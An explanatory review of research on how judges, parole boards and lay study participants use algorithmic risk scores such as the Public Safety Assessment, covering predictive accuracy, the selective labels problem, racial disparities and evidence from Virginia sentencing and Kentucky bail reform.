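# How judges and officials use algorithmic risk assessments

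## Risk scores as advice to judges and officials

A risk assessment is a statistical tool that turns recorded facts about a person into a score for the likelihood of a future event, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Courts and public agencies give these scores to judges, parole boards and caseworkers, who still make the decisions. Researchers study whether these officials follow the scores and whether their decisions improve.

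Much of this research concerns bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the person can go home until trial or must first pay money bail. People who cannot pay stay in jail without having been convicted. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that people can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and that they are more likely to plead guilty while held there. In *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that promotes one of the tools, cites a survey finding that close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a risk assessment at this stage in 2019.

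Judges also see risk scores at sentencing, and parole boards see them when they consider a release. Lin, Jung and colleagues describe both uses as routine in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). Outside the courts, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores calls to its child-protection hotline from 1 to 20. The call worker sees the score and decides whether to open an investigation. However, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn a case away if the score for the risk that the child will end up in care outside the home is 18 or higher (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

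### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool developed with funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. Dozens of US jurisdictions give it to judges, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). It has nine inputs: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any prior sentence to incarceration. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

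The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research publishes all the point values in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). For example, a defendant might be a 21-year-old arrested for a non-violent offense while another charge is pending, with one earlier conviction for a non-violent misdemeanor and nothing else on his record.

| Fact | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
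|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | not counted | 2 | not counted |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total points | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Result | score 3 | score 4 | no flag |

If the current charge had been violent, his violence total would have been 4, enough for the flag. His other two scores would not have changed, because neither counts the current charge. A person with no record who is charged with a very serious violent crime can therefore score very low.

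The PSA itself makes no recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes a local framework that matches scores to release conditions, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes the process. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places the 21-year-old, with scores of 3 and 4, at Risk Level III of five. The recommendation is release with standard supervision, which includes a meeting and a phone call every month. A violence flag would move him up one level. If he were 23, he would lose two points, drop to Level II and face lighter supervision. The same scores can lead to different advice in different places. The New Orleans framework calls for a detention hearing at Level V, whereas the national guide keeps detention out of the matrix.

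The score is a prediction, the recommendation is a local policy about what to do with that prediction, and the decision belongs to the judge. In Kentucky, for example, judges already saw a rating of low, moderate or high risk when, in June 2011, the legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The law did not change how risk was predicted.

A risk score also does not logically imply a recommendation. Imai and colleagues point out that the score estimates what will happen if the judge does not intervene. It does not estimate whether cash bail would change the outcome for that person, so bail may make no difference even when the score is high.

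### How well the scores predict

The usual measure of a tool's predictive power is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If one person who went on to miss court and one who did not are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the tool gave the higher score to the one who missed court, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73.

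Researchers commonly call a value from 0.64 to 0.70 "good" and anything higher "excellent", according to the R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*. These labels are generous, since a tool at 0.65 puts roughly one pair in three in the wrong order. The PSA sometimes does slightly worse than the review's range. In Fulton County, Georgia, DeMichele and colleagues measured 0.62 for missed court dates and 0.65 for both kinds of arrest, according to the summary in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research*.

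The AUC describes how well a tool ranks people by risk, but a court has to choose a cutoff in that ranking. Wherever the cutoff is, some people above it will be false positives, meaning people treated as high risk who would not have offended or missed court. In Harris County, Texas, Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen found that 10.2 percent of people with the PSA's violence flag had a new violent arrest, against 3.6 percent of people without it. The rate was nearly three times as high for flagged people, but a judge who read the flag as a forecast that a particular person would be violent would be wrong about nine times in ten. New Jersey's figures for any new charge show a wider gap, from 9 percent at score 1 to 53 percent at score 6, but almost half of the people with the highest score had no new charge.

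Lowenkamp and colleagues found that false positives were more common among Black defendants than among others in Lucas County, Ohio, although the PSA's arrest scores predicted about equally well for Black and white people. Both results can be true because, when groups have different rates of rearrest, a tool generally cannot give a "high risk" label the same meaning for every group and also make the same rate of errors in each. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain this mathematical limit in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment and judges. They also caution that rearrest is a record of what police detected, so it depends partly on where police look.

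Most tools in use are point systems like the PSA, whose weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and are rounded to whole numbers. Machine learning is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one deployed example in this field, a decision aid for Pennsylvania's parole board.

### From prediction to advice

The study that did most to raise hopes used a much more elaborate model than the courts had. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used bail cases from New York City to train an algorithm that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. When the algorithm chose whom to jail in a simulation, crime, which here means mainly failure to appear in court, fell by up to 24.7 percent with the number of people in jail held constant. Alternatively, the number jailed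 fell by up to 41.9 percent with crime held constant. The simulated policy could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

There was room for improvement because the judges were inconsistent. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed more people at all levels of predicted risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk defendants charged with minor offenses and treating low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious.

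Judges had no say in the New York simulation, but they make the final decision in real courtrooms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore separate three questions that people often confuse: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than an unaided human, and whether a human with the tool decides better than one without it. A tool can rank defendants usefully without outperforming an experienced judge, and a tool that does outperform the judge changes nothing if the judge ignores it. At least in principle, a tool that is weaker than the judge overall might still help by catching the particular mistakes the judge tends to make. The simulation is strong evidence on whether an algorithm can outperform judges, but it doesn't show what judges would do with the algorithm's advice.

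Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as *f(X)*, where *X* is the recorded facts, and the judge's as *g(X, U, ε)*. *U* stands for relevant things missing from the record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. Ideally, a judge with a score would still consider *U* and be less affected by *ε*. But the judge might just as easily trust the score and stop looking for *U*, or override the score because of *ε*.

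Researchers have named several ways this can go wrong. Automation bias means following automated advice despite signs that it is wrong. Suppose the arrest report for the 21-year-old in the earlier example says he threatened a witness, and the judge still releases him on standard supervision because the framework recommends it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes. A judge who released a low-scoring defendant last month, and then read in the newspaper that he had been arrested again, might ignore this month's scores.

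Selective deference means systematically following the tool in some kinds of case and not in others. For example, a judge might accept a recommendation of release for white defendants but set bail for Black defendants with the same scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which overrides of low and moderate ratings were more frequent for Black defendants, and Green and Chen also found racial differences in how lay participants in their experiments used a score. Selective deference is ideal when a judge departs from the tool only where it is wrong, but it is harmful when the departures vary with race or anything else that has little to do with risk.

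It is unclear whether judges are more likely to rubber-stamp risk scores, as is popularly feared, or to ignore them. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that the evidence for automation bias, or deferring too much to a tool, comes largely from cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a right answer exists at the time and a person could in principle find it. Algorithm aversion, or distrust of a tool, shows up mostly in forecasting, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong and users see the tool fail. Bail decisions are also forecasts, so on that reasoning judges should be more prone to ignoring scores than to obeying them. Ben Green, however, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people defer too much to algorithms and typically override the advice in the wrong cases.

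Deference here means a change in a judge's decision caused by seeing the tool's output. Agreement rates alone cannot show it, because a judge who would have released most low-scoring defendants anyway will agree with the tool most of the time, even if its output never influences a decision.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Even with good records of scores and decisions, it is hard to tell whether the judge or the score was right. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and detains 30, and police later rearrest 14 of the 70. These figures don't show whether releasing the 70 defendants with the lowest scores would have led to fewer rearrests.

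Suppose the judge releases 70 people, 14 of whom are rearrested, and the rule would release 55 of the same people. The rule would detain the other 15, who account for 6 of the rearrests, leaving 8 among the 55. But the rule would also release 15 people whom the judge detained, and there is no record of whether they would have been rearrested, because they were in jail. If 3 of them would have been, the rule would result in 11 rearrests, fewer than the judge's 14. If 10 would have been, it would result in 18.

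Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The obvious repair, assuming that the 15 would have behaved like released people with the same scores, works only if the judge detained them for no good reason. If she had read something alarming in the arrest reports, they were more dangerous than their scores implied. The problem also affects validation studies. The Fulton County figures cover only people who left jail before their cases ended, and omit the 13,965 whom the county held throughout. It distorts what judges can learn as well, because they hear when someone they released offends again but never find out which of the people they jailed would have been fine. McKay notes that this imbalance may make decisions harsher.

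Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved the problem by using New York's roughly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some of the kinds of people whom strict judges detain, so the researchers could use those cases to estimate some of the missing outcomes. They had no outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they tested a range of assumptions about them.

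A randomized trial avoids much of this difficulty if it compares judges who see the score with judges who don't. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains the reasoning, which comes from a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose 200 defendants are assigned by coin flip, so that judges see the score for 100 of them and not for the other 100. Chance variation aside, each group contains the same unknown number of people, *N*, who would be rearrested if released. Judges without the score release 70 people, judges with it release 75, and police rearrest 14 in each group. Each group therefore has *N* − 14 detained people who would have been rearrested if released. The number detained needlessly is 30 − (*N* − 14) without the score and 25 − (*N* − 14) with it. The difference is five whatever the value of *N*, so the score reduced the number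 of needless detentions by five.

This holds as long as the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. The same trial can only put upper and lower limits on how the score would have performed with no judge involved, because a score-only rule would release some people whom the judges in both groups detained. Researchers have run such trials with the PSA in Wisconsin and Utah.

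## Experiments on how people adjust to a risk score

Researchers cannot observe the same judge in court deciding the same case both with and without a risk score. Online experiments approximate this comparison by showing the same defendants to two groups of people, only one of which sees the score. If the experiments use past defendants who were all released before trial, they also avoid the selective labels problem, because every defendant's outcome is on record. However, most participants are members of the public whose only stake is a small bonus.

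### Predicting with and without a score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, analyzed predictions from 554 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants from a set of 500 real ones and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested before trial. The profiles gave the defendant's age, type of offense, prior arrests, prior convictions, missed court dates, race and gender. A randomly selected group of 304 participants also saw a risk score.

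Green and Chen built the tool from court records of 47,141 released felony defendants. It used everything in the profile except race and gender. Its AUC was 0.67, which is typical of tools used in American courts.

Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. The bonus depended on a measure called the Brier reward:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested, and 0 otherwise. A participant who answered 30 percent scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the outcome was 0 and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it was 1. Under this formula, participants expect the highest score when they report their true estimate of the risk. If a defendant's true risk is 30 percent, answering 30 percent averages 0.79, whereas answering 50 percent averages 0.75 and answering zero averages 0.70.

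| | People without the score | People with the score | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positives | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped, but people who saw it still did worse than if they had copied it. Over their 25 cases, 64 percent earned less than they would have by copying the score, and 24 percent earned more. When asked how they had used the score, most of those who answered said they had started from it and adjusted, or had made their own estimate first and then taken the score into account. Only ten people said they had followed it completely, and they earned the most.

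None of these rewards is high. Someone who answers 50 percent every time, without reading the profiles, is guaranteed 0.75, and people who weren't shown the risk score earned barely more than that.

To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen calculated its influence on the predictions about each defendant:

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here *c* is the average prediction of people who did not see the score, *t* is the average prediction of people who did, and *r* is the score itself. Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 0.30, the score is 0.50, and people who see it answer 0.42. Then I = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, so the score moved people 60 percent of the way from their own estimate to the tool's. Influence is 0 if people ignore the score and 1 if they adopt it. Because both groups judged the same defendants, the measure distinguishes deference to the score from agreement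 that people would have reached without it.

The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgment. Lay people seem to have been less influenced in another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. Participants in that experiment changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 7 percent counts changed predictions, while the 0.61 measures how far the average prediction moved.

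Participants in *Disparate Interactions* were also bad at judging how well they were doing. Those who felt more confident earned lower rewards. Participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the 25 defendants they saw, but they had no outcomes to check the score against. The finding about confidence is more worrying, because defenders of risk assessments often argue that judges can tell when to rely on them.

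### Where race came in

When the score was lower than participants' own estimates, it had the same influence for Black and white defendants, about 0.6. When the score was higher, it had more influence for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). Green and Chen use the term "disparate interactions" for racial differences like this, which arise from how people respond to a score.

The gap in influence is 26 percent in relative terms, but small in percentage points. A higher score raised the estimated risk by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference of little more than one point. The evidence for the gap is moderate. If race made no difference, a gap in influence at least this large would occur about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.02). For the gap in percentage points, that probability is 7.6 percent, which misses the usual 5 percent cutoff.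 A test that treats all the predictions as independent gives a much stronger result (p = 0.003), but they are not independent, because each participant made 25 of them.

People who saw the score went above it in 30.0 percent of predictions about Black defendants and 22.0 percent of those about white defendants. They went below it in 29.2 percent and 37.2 percent, respectively.

Race did not predict these departures once Green and Chen controlled for other traits. Participants tended to go above the score when a defendant was young, faced a violent charge, had a longer record or had missed court before, and Black defendants in the data had longer records on average. The score already included all these traits, so a participant who raised a score of 40 percent to 50 percent because of a long record would be counting the record twice. Double counting also contributed to the gap in influence,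 but race had its own effect on that gap even after the controls.

The score still improved predictions about Black and white defendants equally, closing a little under 60 percent of the gap in reward between unaided people and the tool for each group. People's departures from the score cannot show whether it widened a racial gap or narrowed an existing one, because they are not compared with the predictions of people who saw no score.

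The participants were lay people who spent about 20 minutes on the task, and the study used a single, fairly weak tool, so these numbers can't be read as estimates of what judges do. Judges know more about risk and may be harder to influence. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10 percent of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict better than they could. But judges also see a defendant's face and name, which could make race matter more. The economist Albright reports a similar racial pattern in how Kentucky judges depart from lenient recommendations.

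### Changing how the score appears

Later in 2019, Green and Chen tested whether presenting a score differently would help people use it better. In their study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, 1,156 people made predictions about bail and 732 predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. Each participant judged 40 cases from a set of 300.

Some participants saw no score, some saw a plain number, and others saw one of four variants. In the first, the answer form was pre-filled with the score. In the second, people made their own prediction before seeing the score and could then revise it. In the third, they also saw an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the score, and in the fourth, they learned the actual outcome after each case. Compared with the plain number, the pre-filled form and the explanation made no significant difference to accuracy,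 but predicting first and learning the outcomes did.

| What people saw | Reward, bail | Reward, loans | Racial gap in influence (bail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 | |
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.38 |
| Score after their own prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.07 |
| Score, then the outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 | 0.38 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 | |

The last column shows the racial gap in cases where the score was higher than the unaided estimate. With the plain score, for example, influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a much wider gap than in the earlier study.

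People did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the score for a case. Even their initial predictions were better than those of people who never saw a score (0.772 against 0.750 for bail), apparently because they had learned from the tool's scores on earlier cases.

Much of the benefit may have come from participants learning how common failure is, with little improvement in telling risky people from safe ones. In the bail sample, 32.3 percent of defendants failed, meaning they missed court or were arrested. Someone who knew only that and answered 30 percent for everybody would have earned about 0.781, almost the same as the best group. For loans, the same answer would have earned 0.806, slightly more than people earned with the plain score.

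Showing people the outcomes made their predictions worse. In that group, 43 percent of people gave the same answer as the tool on their first bail case, but the average on later cases was 26 percent. Their predictions moved toward 0 and 100 percent. Green and Chen suggest that people began to answer this way because the outcomes they saw were always yes or no. Extreme answers can sharply reduce earnings under the Brier reward, because someone who answers zero and is wrong earns nothing. The result counts against the common proposal to train judges with feedback, although feedback on many cases at once might not have the same effect.

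Making people predict first also shrank the racial gap in influence from 0.38 to 0.07. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the researchers measured influence from each person's own first answer in this group and from the average answer of people without a score in the others. But the racial gap in departures, which they measured the same way for everyone, also shrank, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

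No version of the score led people in both settings to rely on it more where it was more accurate. The version with explanations did so for loans, but for bail, people who saw that version, the plain score or the version with outcomes relied on the score less in the cases where it was more accurate. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, warn of "an empty cycle of oversight", in which an agency adopts a tool because its staff misjudge risk and then counts on the same staff to catch the tool's mistakes.

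### When people must decide and not just predict

A judge setting bail must weigh the risk of releasing a defendant against the defendant's liberty, and an official who lends public money may want to help poor applicants even though some will not repay. A risk score could help these decision-makers estimate risk more accurately, but it could also lead them to give risk more weight. Green and Chen (2021) tried to separate these two effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

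In the experiment, 1,040 lay participants reviewed bail cases and 1,100 others reviewed applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and some did not. About three quarters made yes-or-no decisions about 30 defendants or applicants each. The rest estimated the risk for 40 each. The researchers used the average of these estimates as a proxy for the deciders' beliefs about risk, because asking the deciders directly would have drawn their attention to risk and biased the comparison.

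For loans, the score reduced people's average estimate of risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. The rejection rate hardly changed (22.1 percent without the score and 23.1 percent with it), although lower estimates should have reduced it. People who saw the score seemed to need less risk to reject an applicant. At an estimated risk of 30 percent, they had an 18.8 percent chance of rejecting the applicant, compared with 8.7 percent for people without the score. In the researchers' simulation, the rejection rate would have dropped to 14.9 percent if the score had changed only the estimates. It was 23.2 percent when the simulation also included the change in how people weighed risk. Green and Chen therefore attribute 8.3 percentage points of the rejection rate to that change.

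In the bail cases, showing the score made decisions follow risk more closely. It cut the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with an estimated risk of 30 percent and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60 percent. The average detention rate fell from 44.5 to 42.1 percent, and false positives also fell. However, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, and the gap between their detention rates grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. This time a comparison group had no score, so the wider gap counts as an effect of showing it. In the simulation, the extra weight on risk accounted for 1.9 points of racial disparity.

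This interpretation of the loan result assumes that the deciders believed what the estimators believed. But Green and Chen paid only the estimators for accuracy, so the estimators had more reason to take the score seriously. If the deciders mostly ignored it and still thought the applicants were risky, rejections would also have stayed flat, without any change in how much anyone cared about risk. The bail result is harder to explain this way because the score clearly changed decisions there.

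### Advice that fits a stereotype

Green and Chen's participants got advice only from a tool, so their experiments can't show whether people would treat the same advice differently if it came from a human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made that comparison in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021). Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction about the teachers and information that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

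Participants in all three experiments followed the algorithm no more often than the expert. Automation bias would have led them to follow it more often, despite the warning signs. In the second and third experiments, only about one in ten followed the negative advice, so few participants trusted either adviser blindly.

The second experiment also tested "selective adherence", or following algorithmic advice more often when it matches a stereotype of the group concerned. Dutch citizens followed negative advice in 12.3 percent of cases when it concerned an ethnic minority teacher and 8.6 percent when it did not. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who followed negative advice less often when it concerned the minority teacher (5.0 percent) than when it did not (8.3 percent).

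Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm to help choose whom to check for childcare benefit fraud, and had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of them from ethnic minorities. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

This is plausible, and it fits the reversal, since officials anxious not to discriminate might be lenient with a minority teacher. Another possible explanation is that the effect among citizens was never reliable. If there were no real effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8 percent of the time (p = 0.083). The gap also came mostly from people who had a human adviser, among whom the figures were 12.9 and 6.2 percent, compared with 11.6 and 10.6 percent among those who had the algorithm. So even on their own, the citizens'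 results are weak evidence for selective adherence to algorithms.

The scandal explanation also lacks a proper comparison, because the participants and the timing both changed between the two experiments and no civil servants took the test before the scandal. Repeating the test with officials in a country that had no such scandal would help, but no one seems to have done this yet.

### Judges and other professionals

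The closest test with judges varied the defendant's class rather than race. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* reports a controlled experiment with 340 judges who had experience of criminal sentencing. The same risk information made them less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor one. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the judge's sex, race, politics and jurisdiction. The sentences were simulated, and Green and Chen point out that the experiment cannot show whether the judges changed their estimates of risk or the weight they gave it. Still, the result suggests that uneven responses to a score are not limited to online workers.

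Some other professionals barely respond to scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment with a sample of 19,545 during a real admissions cycle in selective US higher education. Admissions officers saw a score beside each application, produced by one of two about equally accurate models chosen at random. On average, a more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

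That is far from the influence of 0.61 among Green and Chen's lay participants, though the experiment compared one score with another rather than with no score. An average near zero can also hide opposite effects on different groups. If a score makes officials more lenient toward rich people and harsher toward poor people, as it did with the 340 judges, the two effects could cancel out in the average even though the decisions become less fair.

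## What changed when courts gave judges risk scores

After Virginia gave judges risk scores at sentencing, sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores. These changes largely offset each other, so total incarceration barely changed. In studies of bail decisions in Kentucky, Wisconsin and Utah, judges followed some of the risk assessments' advice but ignored much of it.

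### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for many drug, larceny and fraud felonies. For people who scored below a cutoff, the guidelines recommended diversion, a punishment such as probation instead of jail or prison. Judges could disregard this recommendation. Garrett and Monahan report in *Judging Risk* that 46 percent of the people who qualified for scoring in 2016 scored below the cutoff.

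In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how judges used the scores, partly by comparing people just below the cutoff with people just above it. People whose scores differ by one point tend to be similar, but only those below the cutoff get the recommendation, so the recommendation probably caused any sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff.

In the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's study, people just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. In the appendix to their published article, the difference in sentence length is 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 3.3 months.

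Even so, fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it. Part of the reason may be that some judges had no treatment program to send people to. *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews, found that use of the scores depended partly on whether a community had alternative programs.

People on both sides of the cutoff had scores, so comparing them cannot show whether the policy reduced incarceration or crime overall. To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes over time among people whose offenses qualified for a score with changes among people whose offenses did not. Suppose incarceration fell from 80 to 77 percent in the first group and from 85 to 83 percent in the second. The second group's drop of 2 percentage points would be the estimate of how much incarceration would have fallen without the scores, so only 1 point of the first group's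 drop would be attributed to them.

Using about 64,600 felony cases, this method gave estimated increases of 1.0 percentage point in incarceration and 0.8 points in new felony convictions within three years. Chance could explain both. The confidence interval for new convictions runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.8, so a meaningful reduction in crime is unlikely. When Stevenson and Doleac counted the three years from release instead of from sentencing, new convictions rose by 1.6 points, which is harder to explain by chance. But when they counted new charges instead of convictions, the rise was 0.8 points, which chance could easily explain.

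### Why reoffending did not fall

Virginia's judges had started to match sentences more closely to risk, which should have reduced crime if they learned something new from the scores. Stevenson and Doleac think the way judges treated young defendants partly explains why it didn't. Young people reoffend more often, so they get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge.

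The scores still raised young defendants' incarceration rate by 4 to 5 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac simulated sentences as if judges had followed every recommendation, and the relative rise was 15 points. The appendix to the published article includes four other sets of simulated sentences, which give relative rises of 8 to 16 points.

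Full compliance also lowered overall incarceration by 7 to 19 points in three of those four simulations. Incarceration rose by 5 points in the other, apparently because that simulation gave everyone above the cutoff an average sentence, which is rarely zero. So the judges' discretion protected young people but also kept many low-risk people in jail.

A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may know that he is likely to reoffend but consider him less to blame because he is young. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research counted such choices as prediction errors. If they are right, studies such as Kleinberg and colleagues' New York simulation overestimate how much judges would gain from better predictions. The argument is weaker for bail than for sentencing, because bail law concerns court appearance and public safety, not blame. But Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant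 to jail young people before trial too.

They also tested whether prison itself had made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which would have canceled out the benefit of locking them up. They found no sign of this. Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

### Race in Virginia

The scores had no detectable effect on the statewide racial gap in incarceration, although the estimates for sentence length are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in the gap there. But Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. The difference remained when Stevenson and Doleac controlled for a second risk prediction that used race as an input, so it does not seem to reflect a higher risk that the official score missed.

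According to the 2019 version, the racial gap widened in the courts where the scores appeared to influence judges most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient toward high-scoring white defendants than high-scoring Black defendants. Full compliance with the scores might not have narrowed the gap. In the published appendix's simulations, it made little difference to the racial gap in incarceration, and in one of the four it clearly widened the gap in sentence length.

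A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, led by Yi-Jen Ho, is more favorable to the scores. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the recommendations made low-risk people 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's results, which also showed more leniency below the cutoff. Ho likewise found that judges more often refused diversion to Black defendants who were recommended for it.

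Ho's claim that following the recommendations reduces reoffending is less convincing. About 14 percent of people reoffended when the judge accepted a diversion recommendation, compared with 25.7 percent when the judge rejected it and chose incarceration. But judges may have rejected the recommendation for people who seemed more dangerous, and those people might have reoffended more often whatever the sentence.

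### Kentucky's recommendations

Virginia introduced scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which changed judges' decisions. In Kentucky, the scores came first. A court officer would phone a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and could mention the defendant's risk rating. A 2011 law then recommended release without money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk, who made up about 90 percent of the total. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

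Judges used that freedom often. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that releases without money bail rose only to about 35 percent and then slipped back. The legislature had asked for a drastic change, setting the cutoff for recommending release without money bail at 14 on a scale that ran to 24. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a policy in line with the judges' existing habits would have set the cutoff at 4.

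Albright used the change in the law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. She first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which never had a recommendation. After the law took effect, release without money bail in the low- and moderate-risk group rose by 15 percentage points from about 31 percent. Her sample excludes offenses for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, so her release rates are not directly comparable with the 35 percent.

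She then compared cases near the cutoff. After the law, judges released people just below the cutoff without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often than people just above it. Besides getting a different recommendation, people just above the cutoff had a "high risk" label and more often had a prior felony conviction. Before the law, when there was no recommendation, these other differences came with a gap of 6.5 points. Subtracting that gap leaves about 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of roughly 40 percent over the 16 percent release rate just above the cutoff.

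The law also made judges consider the risk rating, which had been optional. To separate this change from the effect of the recommendation, Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the rating. She compared release rates on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. The gap was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already used the ratings in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent, she puts the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 points, or an increase of 30 to 40 percent in these marginal cases.

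### Why a recommendation matters when the score is already known

If a recommendation mattered only as information about risk, it should have had no effect on judges who already knew the rating. Albright's explanation is that it protects them from blame. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

P(detention) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of a visible mistake

P(detention) is the chance that the defendant stays in jail if the judge sets money bail, and P(misconduct) is the chance of a new arrest or missed court date if the judge does not. Each is multiplied by the harm that outcome would do to the judge's reputation. Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct and the judge rates the harm from a visible mistake at 10, for an expected harm of 2. Money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge rates the harm from that at 3, for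 an expected harm of 1.5. The judge sets bail because 1.5 is less than 2.

Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If the defendant is arrested again, the judge can say that she followed the recommendation, so the cost of a mistake falls to 6. The expected cost of release is now 1.2, so she releases him, even though she still thinks his risk of rearrest is 20 percent.

The clearest support for the idea that ratings shield judges from blame comes from people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges learn almost nothing new from a "low risk" rating for these people, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent. But Albright's data do not measure blame directly, and judges who respected the legislature's wishes, or who disliked having to give a reason for an override, would have behaved much the same way.

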